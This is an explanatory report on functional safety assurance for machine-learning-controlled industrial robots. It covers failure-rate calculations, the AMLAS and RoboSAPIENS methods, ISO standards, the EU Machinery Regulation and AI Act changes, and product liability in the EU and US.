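Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine controls, grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e. Each level limits the average rate of dangerous failures, which leave the function unable to protect anyone. The limit does not cover safe failures, such as a scanner breaking in a way that stops the arm.

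| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| a | fewer than 100 |
| b | fewer than 10 |
| c | fewer than 3 |
| d | fewer than 1 |
| e | fewer than 0.1 |

Suppose a company tried to demonstrate level d, DGUV's requirement for robots that share space with people, just by running the robot. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. By the same reasoning as for a perfect trial score, the company would need

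$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-6}} \approx 3{,}000{,}000\ \text{hours}$$

One cell would have to run continuously for 342 years, and 100 identical cells for almost three and a half years. A single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. The hours also count only if somebody would have noticed a failure, since a scanner that nobody approaches can stop detecting people for weeks before anyone finds out.

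Engineers therefore calculate the rate from the design and from data on its components. Take a contactor, a switch that cuts the motors' power, and suppose that this type fails dangerously once in 50 years on average. That is 2.3 failures per million hours, too many for level d. With two contactors in series, either can cut the power. If a circuit tests both every 24 hours, and 2% of failures have a cause that disables both at once, such as an overheated cabinet, the combined rate is roughly

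$$(2.3\times10^{-6})^2 \times 24 + 0.02 \times 2.3\times10^{-6} \approx 4.6\times10^{-8}\ \text{per hour}$$

This is 0.046 per million hours, which leaves plenty of room for the scanner and the other components. Nearly all of this rate comes from the shared causes.

A neural network doesn't fit this method because its mistakes depend on the input, not on wear as a switch's failures do. If it misses a crouching worker, a second copy will miss them too, so the proportion of shared failures is 100% instead of 2%. Even two differently trained networks can miss the same worker if neither was trained on images of people crouching.

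Functional safety standards call such failures systematic, because only a change to the design or the way it was developed can remove them. Ordinary software has them too, and engineers control them by specifying what the program should do, then reviewing and testing the code against that specification. But as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) explains, machine learning depends less on a specification than on data, and a model trained on data that omits important cases will be wrong. No document specifies what each of a network's millions of weights should be. In the control-unit cell, a scanner is much easier to justify than a learned model. A runtime guard with a mathematical proof can also be good evidence, as long as the safety case covers the proof's assumptions.

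### AMLAS: building the case alongside the network

A factory may still want to use a network for something that affects safety. Suppose it replaces the gauge with a camera and a network that judges whether each unit is properly seated. AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, has six stages for building the safety case for such a component:

1. Scoping: the team decides what the component must do to keep people safe, whatever technology it uses. Here it might have to reject 99 of every 100 loose units. If an electrical test also catches loose units, the network's target can be lower.
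2. Safety requirements: engineers turn this into measurable requirements, such as detecting any gap above 0.5 mm under all the lighting in the cell. Overall accuracy is a poor measure. If 1% of units are loose, a network that passes everything is 99% accurate.
3. Data: the team specifies images that match the real cell, cover its conditions, have correct labels and include enough loose units. It then collects separate sets for training, internal tests and verification.
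4. Learning: developers train several candidate networks, record the reasons for their choices and select the one that best meets the safety requirements.
5. Verification: people who are sufficiently independent of the developers test that network on images the developers have never had.
6. Deployment: the team installs the network, tests the whole cell in realistic situations and monitors the assumptions. If the light becomes too dim, for instance, the cell could send its units to a human inspector.

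Each stage produces a written argument with its evidence, and a failure can send the team back to an earlier stage. For data, Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a network for detecting acute kidney failure, where 93.6% of the training data came from men. They also warn about mathematical proofs that are hard to interpret. A proof that tiny changes to an image's pixels don't alter the result is little evidence of how the network performs in rain, or with an oily lens in a factory.

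AMLAS takes the safety requirements for the whole machine as given. York's later guidance, SACE, has eight stages and covers the complete system in its surroundings. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE as sitting above AMLAS.

AMLAS also concentrates on networks trained on labelled examples before they go into service. It is harder to apply to a policy that learned by trial and error, because a movement may be harmless alone but dangerous as part of a sequence. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted the method by replacing the three data sets with plans for training, internal tests and verification. As an example, they trained a simulated delivery vehicle to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and several unsafe zones.

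| Test | Reached the goal | Average time steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | at least 60% | no more than 20 | no more than 10% |
| Internal test, 1,000 random starts | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification, 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification, 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed both tests with random starts but missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. The difference in reaching the goal could easily be chance, but the longer time in unsafe zones is more convincing evidence of a real difference. Even the random tests were too lenient about time in unsafe zones, because the requirement limited each mission to 20 time steps and the researchers checked only the average. With an average of 15.5, many missions may have exceeded 20.

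An assembly team could run the same kind of targeted test by starting the robot with the bracket at the edge of the jig or the control unit crooked in the gripper. An average success rate from ordinary starts would not show how the robot handles such cases.

### Where a safety function may use machine learning

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024) covers machine learning both inside safety functions and in the equipment those functions protect. It is a technical report, so it gives information and doesn't set requirements. Established functional safety standards don't deal with AI, and some forbid it (ISO/IEC, 2024). The report's example classification scheme starts with how the machine learning is used. The last column applies the scheme to the control-unit cell.

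| Usage level | Role of the machine learning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions inside a safety system | A camera network that stops the arm for people |
| A2 | Works inside a safety system but can't make its decisions | A network that warns of a dirty scanner window |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop a safety system | A program that suggests tests for the scanner's software |
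| C | Is not part of a safety function but can affect it indirectly | A policy whose failures often bring people into the cell |
| D | Has no effect on a safety function, because engineers have separated the two | A policy that can't alter the scanner, the brakes or what they have to cope with |

The scheme also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods to fill gaps in those standards. For Class III, nobody knew of a set of methods that would be sufficient when the report appeared in January 2024. ISO/IEC expects deep-learning models to fall mostly into Class II or III.

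At levels A to C, the scheme has no accepted route for Class III technology, and any learning must finish before the system goes into service. At level D, existing ways of reducing risk are enough for every class, and the system may keep learning in service. The distinction between levels C and D therefore matters a great deal when classifying an assembly policy.

ISO/IEC's example of level C is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and a policy that fails 72 times a shift does that. Developers will prefer level D because the policy isn't connected to the scanner. To justify level D, the company would have to show that the protection is adequate however often the policy fails and however it holds the part.

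ISO/IEC is developing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts. Part 1 will set requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from Germany's standards body, DIN. Part 2 will give guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will contain examples. Its catalogue entry lists a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. National standards bodies can still demand changes after that stage, so a company would be unwise to base a safety case on the draft's details.

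### When the robot or the part changes

A safety case describes one version of the cell, so each change raises the question of which evidence still applies.

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy | Success trials, expected number of visits to the cell, alarm threshold of a failure detector | Scanner tests, stopping time, contact measurements for the worst permitted movement |
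| Heavier or sharper part | Contact measurements, stopping time, drop tests, tests of the seating check | Scanner tests, failure data for switches |
| Moved bench | Layout of the scanned area, list of places where the arm can trap a hand | Stopping time, failure data for switches |
| Policy that learns in service | All trials of the policy, from the first update | Evidence that holds for any command the policy could give |

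Someone still has to check the evidence in the last column, for instance whether the robot's grip exposes a different edge of the bracket after retraining.

Small changes can matter too. In the earlier example of a trapped hand, the arm had an effective mass of 10 kg, including a 2 kg load, and was allowed to move at up to 0.32 m/s. If the load doubles to 4 kg at the same speed, the calculated force rises from 280 to about 307 newtons. The arm would have to slow to 0.30 m/s to stay within the limit.

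Continual learning causes the most trouble because there is no clear point at which to repeat the tests. ISO/IEC warns that it gradually moves a system away from the behaviour engineers tested. It can also make a model better at common cases but worse at rare, critical ones, so the success rate might rise while the robot becomes more dangerous. A company can avoid much of the problem by letting the robot collect data in service, retraining the policy separately and installing each numbered version only after testing it.

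### RoboSAPIENS: checking an adaptation before using it

The European research project RoboSAPIENS is trying to let robots adapt in service without a complete new approval each time. Larsen, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic safe adaptation in unprecedented situations*, describe the plan. It extends an established control loop for self-adapting software with a step called Legitimate. One of the project's four industrial cases is a robot that takes laptops apart. According to *Identifying Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Robotics with Large Language Models* (2025), it has to unsnap the casing, remove the small screws and peel tape off the screen cable. If a screw won't turn, the loop works as follows:

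1. Monitor: the sensors and cameras detect that the screw hasn't moved.
2. Analyse: the program compares the readings with earlier cases to find the cause.
3. Plan: it proposes a response, such as a different tool or more force.
4. Legitimate: it simulates the plan and checks it against the safety and performance requirements.
5. Execute: the robot carries out the plan if it passes.

The program stores the outcome for later use. A second program, the trustworthiness checker, sits between the loop and the robot's controller. Larsen and colleagues added it because an approved plan may still rest on wrong assumptions. They put "guarantee" in quotation marks because neither program can correct for false sensor data.

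The Legitimate step depends heavily on the simulation. Whether extra force frees the screw or makes the tool slip depends on friction, which simulators model poorly. The simulation may also be too slow when people are nearby. In a second industrial case, the loop replans a robot's movement if, for example, a worker suddenly changes direction, and simulates the new plan under worst-case conditions. If the simulation takes half a second, someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in that time, so the robot would still need a separate, fast way to stop.

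The project started in January 2024, and its results so far mostly concern tools for building and testing the loop. In July 2025, *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) described the project as in an early phase. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) presents a tool that uses a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot, to detect unfamiliar conditions and start the planning step. The researchers evaluated it on two of the project's industrial cases. *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) presents a way to test mobile robots around people. The robot in that study was still due to receive the loop.

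*UAMTERS* (2026) assesses the quality of tests using mutation analysis, in which engineers deliberately put small faults into a program and count how many the tests catch. If the tests catch 60 of 100 faults, they would probably miss many real ones. This is useful for judging the Legitimate step, because passing weak tests is little evidence that a plan is safe. *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (May 2026) examines how people and language models can identify sources of uncertainty. None of these studies is a trial of a robot that changed its own behaviour in regular production with the loop's approval.

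If such a robot is built, nobody will be able to examine each new behaviour beforehand. The safety case would have to show that the checking programs reject dangerous plans, which makes those programs safety functions.

### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to use the machine. They start from the claim that the machine is safe and look for evidence to support it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever supports an existing belief. She wanted engineers to look instead for ways a system could be unsafe.

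In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined work on the safety case. A long run of successes could encourage the same assumption about a robot that has learned its task.

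Independent review is the most common reply. AMLAS keeps the verification data from the developers, and Hawkins and colleagues recommend separate teams or organisations for more critical systems. Reviewers can also catch plain mistakes. For example, the printed formulas for Imrie and colleagues' computer check mix up the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results suggest that the researchers ran the correct version. But review alone is not enough, since the Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser.

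Defenders of safety cases also recommend including counter-arguments in the case. Next to a claim such as "the arm stops before anyone can reach it", the team would list ways it could be false: someone leans over the scanned area, a technician moves the bench, or the brakes wear. For each one, the team must then give evidence against it or openly admit that there is none. This makes weak points harder to overlook, although the people who write the list may share blind spots. Imrie and colleagues' tests near the obstacle are a good example of looking for failure, but the same researchers devised both the vehicle and the tests.

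Monitoring in service can reveal problems that nobody on the team imagined. Dangerous failures should happen less than once in a million hours, which is too rare to wait for, so the factory has to monitor the safety case's assumptions instead. In the control-unit cell, every visit to clear a failure also triggers a stop, and the controller can record how long the arm took to brake. With 72 visits a shift, worn brakes should soon show up in the data. If the braking time rises from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, the required scanner distance increases from 1.04 m to 1.25 m, and the first claim in the safety case is no longer true.

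## Standards and law: what proof a manufacturer must give

Standards and laws determine who must produce the evidence in a safety case and who checks it. The main rules for industrial robots cover hazards, protective measures and responsibility. None of them sets a minimum success rate at the task, so the success rate matters only where it affects one of those three, for example when someone has to enter the cell after a failure.

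### ISO 10218: the robot, the cell and the application

ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts because two companies usually share the work. Part 1 applies to the robot's manufacturer, which must provide safety functions such as a monitored speed limit and state how long the arm takes to stop. Part 2 applies to the integrator, the company that combines the arm with a gripper, parts, fixtures and safeguards. In the control-unit cell, the manufacturer would supply the arm's stopping time, and the integrator would use it to calculate how far the scanner must reach.

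This division of work is also why the 2025 edition uses "collaborative" to describe only applications, not robots. The arm's manufacturer can't know whether a customer will put a foam cover or a sharp bracket in the gripper, so only the integrator can establish whether people can safely work alongside the robot.

Neither part of the standard has special requirements for machine learning, so an integrator can treat a policy like any other program, provided the safety functions protect people whatever the policy commands. This approach works well for the risk of being hit, because a scanner and a speed limit don't depend on how the policy was trained. But the standard doesn't cover how to test a network that detects people, or which tests to repeat after retraining. Integrators have to look for that guidance elsewhere, for example in ISO/IEC's technical report on AI and functional safety.

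The American industry association A3 adopted both parts in 2025 as the US national standard ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, so a manufacturer can design one robot for both markets. A3 also planned a third part for companies that use robot cells.

Robots that have to balance need different rules, because they can fall on someone when they lose power. ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that actively keep themselves upright on legs or wheels. It was at the working-draft stage in 2025, and ISO's usual timetable allows up to three years for a new standard. Until ISO publishes it, the maker of a humanoid such as Digit 5 has no dedicated international standard for showing that the robot can stop or sit down safely next to a person.

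### Who has to prove what under the EU's Machinery Regulation

Standards are voluntary, but anyone who sells or starts using a machine in the EU must meet legal requirements. The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe.

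In the European Union, the manufacturer has to assess the risks, reduce them, document the results and declare that the machine meets the requirements. The CE marking signals this declaration. A factory that builds a robot cell for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. An arm sold without a tool is usually "partly completed machinery", because it can't yet do a specific job, so whoever completes the cell has to assess the whole cell. But an assembly that lacks only the software for its job already counts as a complete machine, and its manufacturer has to include that software in the assessment. A company therefore can't avoid assessing a policy by installing it after delivery.

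Machines designed for research and temporary use in laboratories are exempt. This would cover many of the experiments that produce published success rates, but probably not a pilot on a line that builds cars for customers.

How much outside checking a machine needs depends on whether its category appears in Annex I of the Regulation.

| Category | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Not listed in Annex I | The manufacturer alone |
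| Annex I, Part B, such as protective devices that detect people | The manufacturer alone if it follows harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| Annex I, Part A, such as self-evolving safety components | A notified body in every case |

A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard, a machine built to it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

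Part A includes safety components that rely on machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It also includes machines with such a system built in, but for these the notified body has to assess only that system. The notified body can examine a sample machine, approve the manufacturer's quality system or examine an individual unit. Examining the unit is the obvious choice for a cell that a company builds only once.

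Most assembly policies would not need this outside assessment, even if they fail often. The European Union defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function but isn't necessary for the machine to work, or that ordinary parts could replace. A policy such as FLUX-mimic doesn't fit this definition, because the arm can't mount a control unit without it and a scanner and brakes would protect people. This changes if the manufacturer relies on the policy for protection, as when an integrator leaves out a separate force limit because the policy has learned to push gently. The policy then ensures a safety function, and a notified body may have to assess it, depending on whether it counts as self-evolving.

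### Duties for machines that act and learn by themselves

The Machinery Regulation also sets requirements for the control systems of machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy. These requirements apply even if the learned part has no safety function:

- The control system must not make the machine "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space".
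- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Where relevant, the machine must tell operators what it plans to do, "such as what it is going to do and why".
- If software makes safety decisions, the machine must be able to record data on them, and the data must be kept for a year.

A thousand successful trials would be weak evidence for the first requirement, because the next movement might still leave the permitted space. A separate guard that enforces the boundary would be much better evidence. Mahler (2024) points out in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that the manufacturer has to define the limits, even though the user often decides what the robot does and where, and changes both over time. He expects future standards to specify how those limits can change safely.

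Explaining the robot's plans is also difficult. A projector could show FLUX-mimic's next movement, but only shortly beforehand. The network produces no explanation for the movement, and a label such as "inserting control unit" would describe the task rather than the reason for a particular swing of the arm. The requirement applies only "where relevant", so how much an assembly robot has to communicate is open to argument.

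Another rule covers robots that learn in service. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the robot nor its operators may change them in a way that could create a hazard, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase". A robot may therefore learn a faster way to insert a control unit, but it may not raise its own speed limit.

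Manufacturers of robots that drive or walk have further duties. According to Mahler, a supervisor must be able to stop an autonomous mobile machine from a distance or move it to a safe state, and the machine must either stay in a designated zone or detect obstacles. A new AEON unit at BMW's Leipzig plant would fall under these rules if Hexagon put it into service after the Regulation starts to apply. Mahler also notes that manufacturers have to consider the psychological stress of working near a robot. Trial reports rarely include measurements of this stress.

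Some general requirements are more relevant to the policy's ordinary mistakes. The EU Regulation requires control systems to be designed so that errors in their logic don't lead to hazardous situations and, in particular, so that held parts don't fall. If a policy opens the gripper too early above someone's foot, that is a safety problem as well as a failed attempt. The manufacturer could put a tray or a barrier under the arm's path instead of proving that the policy never drops anything.

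Inspectors may find a learned policy harder to examine than an ordinary program. They can ask for the source code or the programming logic if they need it to check compliance. The European Union defines source code as "unambiguous and understandable to humans". That definition fits the code that runs a neural network, but hardly fits the millions of numbers inside it. An inspector would learn far more from training records and test results.

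### When a change makes the factory a manufacturer

A company that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it and has to assess it again. In the European Union's definition, a physical or digital change is substantial only if all of the following are true:

1. It happens after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
2. The manufacturer neither foresaw nor planned it.
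3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Suppose a factory retrains a policy and the success rate falls from 95% to 90%. At one part a minute, people may have to clear 48 failures in an eight-hour shift instead of 24. The risk has probably increased, but if the existing restart lock is still good enough, the change isn't substantial.

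Suppose the factory also raises the arm's speed limit from 1 to 1.5 m/s because the new policy works faster. With the same reaction time and braking strength as in the earlier distance calculation, the scanner has to stop the arm when someone is 1.52 m away instead of 1.04 m. If the existing scanner can cover the larger area, the factory can argue that it hasn't added a protective device. If the factory has to install a second scanner and connect it to the safety controller, the change is probably substantial.

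The definition therefore depends more on what happens to the safeguards than on how much the policy has changed. Installing a new network may not require a new conformity assessment if the safeguards are adequate, but a small software change may require one if it makes another scanner necessary. This makes sense for hazards that the safeguards control, but it works less well for hazards that depend on the policy itself, such as a new way of gripping a bracket that exposes a sharp edge.

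Manufacturers can avoid much of the uncertainty by planning for updates. The European Union expects the original risk assessment to cover foreseeable software updates, including risks from behaviour that is meant to evolve. A manufacturer that intends to retrain a robot every month could specify the permitted speeds, forces, parts and workspace, and the tests each version must pass. An update within those limits would then be a planned change.

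### What counts as self-evolving?

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". The term could be read narrowly, to cover only systems that keep changing after they enter service, or broadly, to cover any trained model, even one whose weights stay fixed after training.

The certification company Intertek (2025) argues for the broad reading, and includes pretrained neural networks and policies that have finished reinforcement learning. It says the risk comes from behaviour that nobody wrote down and that may be hard to predict in new situations, and that freezing a model doesn't remove this risk. Intertek refers to expert interpretations without naming them. It also has a commercial interest, because it sells certification and a broad reading would create more work for certifiers.

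The Regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, partly support the broad reading. They justify outside assessment by citing the "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity" of self-evolving systems, and a frozen network is still opaque and dependent on its training data. The recitals also exempt software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". This exemption might cover a frozen network, although a supporter of the broad reading can reply that nobody programmed the network's behaviour in the usual sense.

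The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" supports the narrow reading. A frozen network can't learn in service, and its developers changed its weights during training. The Regulation also refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to hazards that arise over its lifetime from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour. Both phrases better fit a robot that keeps changing. Mahler calls these systems "self-learning", and his main worry is that a robot could learn behaviour that its original risk assessment didn't cover. That worry is much stronger for a model that learns in service.

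The wording slightly supports the narrow reading, but the stated reasons for outside assessment support the broad one. Guidance from the Commission could help, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The table shows the result of each reading in common cases, assuming the policies have no safety function and the detectors are frozen.

| System | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
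|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | The manufacturer assesses it alone | The manufacturer assesses it alone, with the extra duties for self-evolving machines |
| Policy retrained monthly by engineers | Same as a frozen policy, if engineers test and install each version | Same as a frozen policy |
| Detector of people, sold separately | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover all the requirements | Notified body |
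| Detector of people, built into a machine | The manufacturer assesses it alone, unless the machine is listed in Annex I for another reason | Notified body, for the detector only |

A policy retrained every month would probably count as self-evolving on either reading if a program collects the robot's data, trains a new version and installs it without anyone's approval. The weights stay fixed between updates, but the whole system still evolves in service. If a person tests each new version before it is installed, the narrow classification is easier to defend, and this is also better engineering practice.

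For a detector sold separately, the dispute currently makes little practical difference. EUROGIP reports that no harmonised standards on AI are available yet under the Machinery Regulation. Without a standard that covers all the requirements, the manufacturer needs a notified body anyway.

The dispute matters most for a detector that a company develops as part of its own machine. A company that buys a frozen network as a separate component to stop an arm would get a device that a notified body has checked, but a company that builds the same network into its machine might, on the narrow reading, only have to assess the network itself. A worker whom the network fails to detect is in the same danger either way, so companies have good reason to seek an outside assessment even where the law may not require it.

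### Moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct reach

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including rules on training data, human oversight and accuracy. Mahler explains that AI in a machine could be high-risk if it was a safety component that needed third-party assessment under the Machinery Regulation. The argument about self-evolving behaviour therefore affects both laws. An ordinary assembly policy without a safety function would usually not be high-risk.

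The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how these requirements apply to machinery. In force since 27 July 2026, it moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists product laws. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A, but most of them apply to products under Section B only once the EU has written them into the law for that kind of product.

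The Commission must now add the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a law it adopts under powers given by the European Parliament and the Council. The delegated act must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. It must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council have two months to object, and either can extend this period by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would need to adopt the delegated act by around the start of April 2028.

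In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. The Regulation doesn't yet contain the specific requirements those standards would support, although its general safety requirements apply in full from January 2027.

In an article in Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation objects that the change leaves workers without AI-specific protection until August 2028. The article describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of the cause. It reports that the Commission has proposed adding the missing requirements, but that nobody yet knows exactly how each one will carry over. The confederation wants a timetable, a role in the drafting and a guarantee that the new rules won't be weaker. It adds that standards can explain how to meet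 a legal requirement but can't replace one.

The move itself causes less of this delay than the article suggests. The same Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for AI in products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, so they would not have applied to machinery any earlier if machinery had stayed in Section A. The unions' concern about the content is better founded, because a requirement to "reflect" the AI Act leaves the Commission some freedom in what it writes.

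The Machinery Regulation also has more AI rules than the unions imply. It already requires that a self-evolving safety system be able to record safety decisions. But the manufacturer keeps these records only to prove compliance to the authorities, so the forklift driver or a safety representative might not get to see them. If the braking system used a frozen network, even this recording requirement might not apply under the narrow reading.

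The unions are also concerned about the AI Act's new definition of a safety component, which focuses on systems intended to prevent or reduce risks. It excludes systems meant only for purposes such as convenience, automation or better performance. An emergency brake that detects people would still qualify, because its purpose is to prevent injury. The definition also still covers components whose failure endangers people. It is less clear whether a learned policy qualifies, since its purpose is automation but a malfunction could make the robot drop a part on someone.

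Industry wanted machinery moved because companies feared having to prove the same things twice. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by a technology industry association, welcomes the end of "double conformity assessment" and puts the saving for a typical small or medium-sized company at up to €600,000 in the first year. That figure draws on a report by a German AI association and an investment firm's institute, and it could apply only to companies whose machines contain high-risk AI. A company that protects people with an ordinary scanner and uses learning only to perform the task would save little or nothing.

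Mahler found that the AI Act already let a manufacturer assess such a system through the Machinery Regulation's procedure, with the AI requirements added, so "double assessment" is also a slight exaggeration. The duplication he describes is in the requirements. For instance, the AI Act requires event logs to be kept for at least six months, while the Machinery Regulation requires data on safety decisions to be kept for a year. Merging such rules would save work without reducing safety, provided the merged rule keeps the stricter parts of both.

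### Liability when the software changes after sale

The Machinery Regulation applies mainly before an accident. Afterwards, an injured person may be able to claim compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market or into service after that date.

The directive explicitly treats software as a product, so the supplier of a policy can be liable as well as the manufacturer of the arm. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court has to consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. A policy that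 succeeds in 99.9% of attempts can still be defective if its failures endanger people, for example by causing the arm to throw parts at them.

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, including updates, that was still under the manufacturer's control. If a company sells a robot in 2027 and sends out a retrained policy in 2029 that swings the arm through a walkway, it can't escape liability by showing that the 2027 version was safe. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

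Liability is less clear if the factory retrains the policy itself. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as its manufacturer, and the Machinery Regulation defines what counts as substantial for machinery. Retraining that makes the robot more dangerous but requires no new safeguards may not qualify. The original manufacturer could still argue that the defect arose later and outside its control. An injured worker might then have to rely on national rules about employers and accident insurance.

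Most injured people would find it very hard to prove a defect in a neural network, so the directive shifts some of the burden of proof. If the claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the claimant shows that the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

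The logs required by the Machinery Regulation could be important evidence. The Regulation limits their purpose to proving compliance, but Mahler notes that other laws might still require a company to disclose them. Data on safety decisions could also be deleted before an injured person sues, because the Regulation requires the data to be kept for only one year, while the directive allows three years to sue after the person learns of the harm, the defect and who is responsible. A careful manufacturer would preserve the data after any accident, along with the exact version of the policy that was running.

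### The United States: duties on employers and lawsuits after injuries

A manufacturer can sell an industrial robot in the United States without first completing a federal procedure like CE marking. The main legal duties fall on the employer. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, so its inspectors apply general rules on machine guarding and disconnecting power, and the employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. Following R15.06 is voluntary, but an inspector or a lawyer can cite it to show that the industry knew about a hazard and how to control it.

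State product liability laws give manufacturers a reason to test and document their robots, although a court examines that evidence only after someone has been hurt. Workers' compensation usually pays an injured employee without proof of fault, but in return it generally prevents them from suing their employer. They can still sue the company that made the robot or built the cell, as Robert Williams's family did after his death at Ford.

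In the EU, the manufacturer must prepare its evidence before the robot starts work, which is better for finding hazards early, but in most cases nobody outside the company has to check that evidence first. An American employer that requires compliance with R15.06 in its purchase contract could get much the same evidence as a European manufacturer produces when it assesses its own machine.

OSHA's lockout/tagout rule addresses the kind of accident that killed Williams and Urada. Before people service a machine that could start unexpectedly, they must isolate it from its energy sources and lock it off. Minor servicing during normal production is exempt if it is routine, repetitive and integral to production, and if other measures protect the worker effectively. A robot that needs help 24 times a shift gives its owner a strong incentive to rely on this exception, since a full lockout each time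 would greatly reduce production. Making the robot's control policy more reliable would reduce that incentive, but for each remaining visit the employer would still have to show that the arm couldn't move while someone was within reach.
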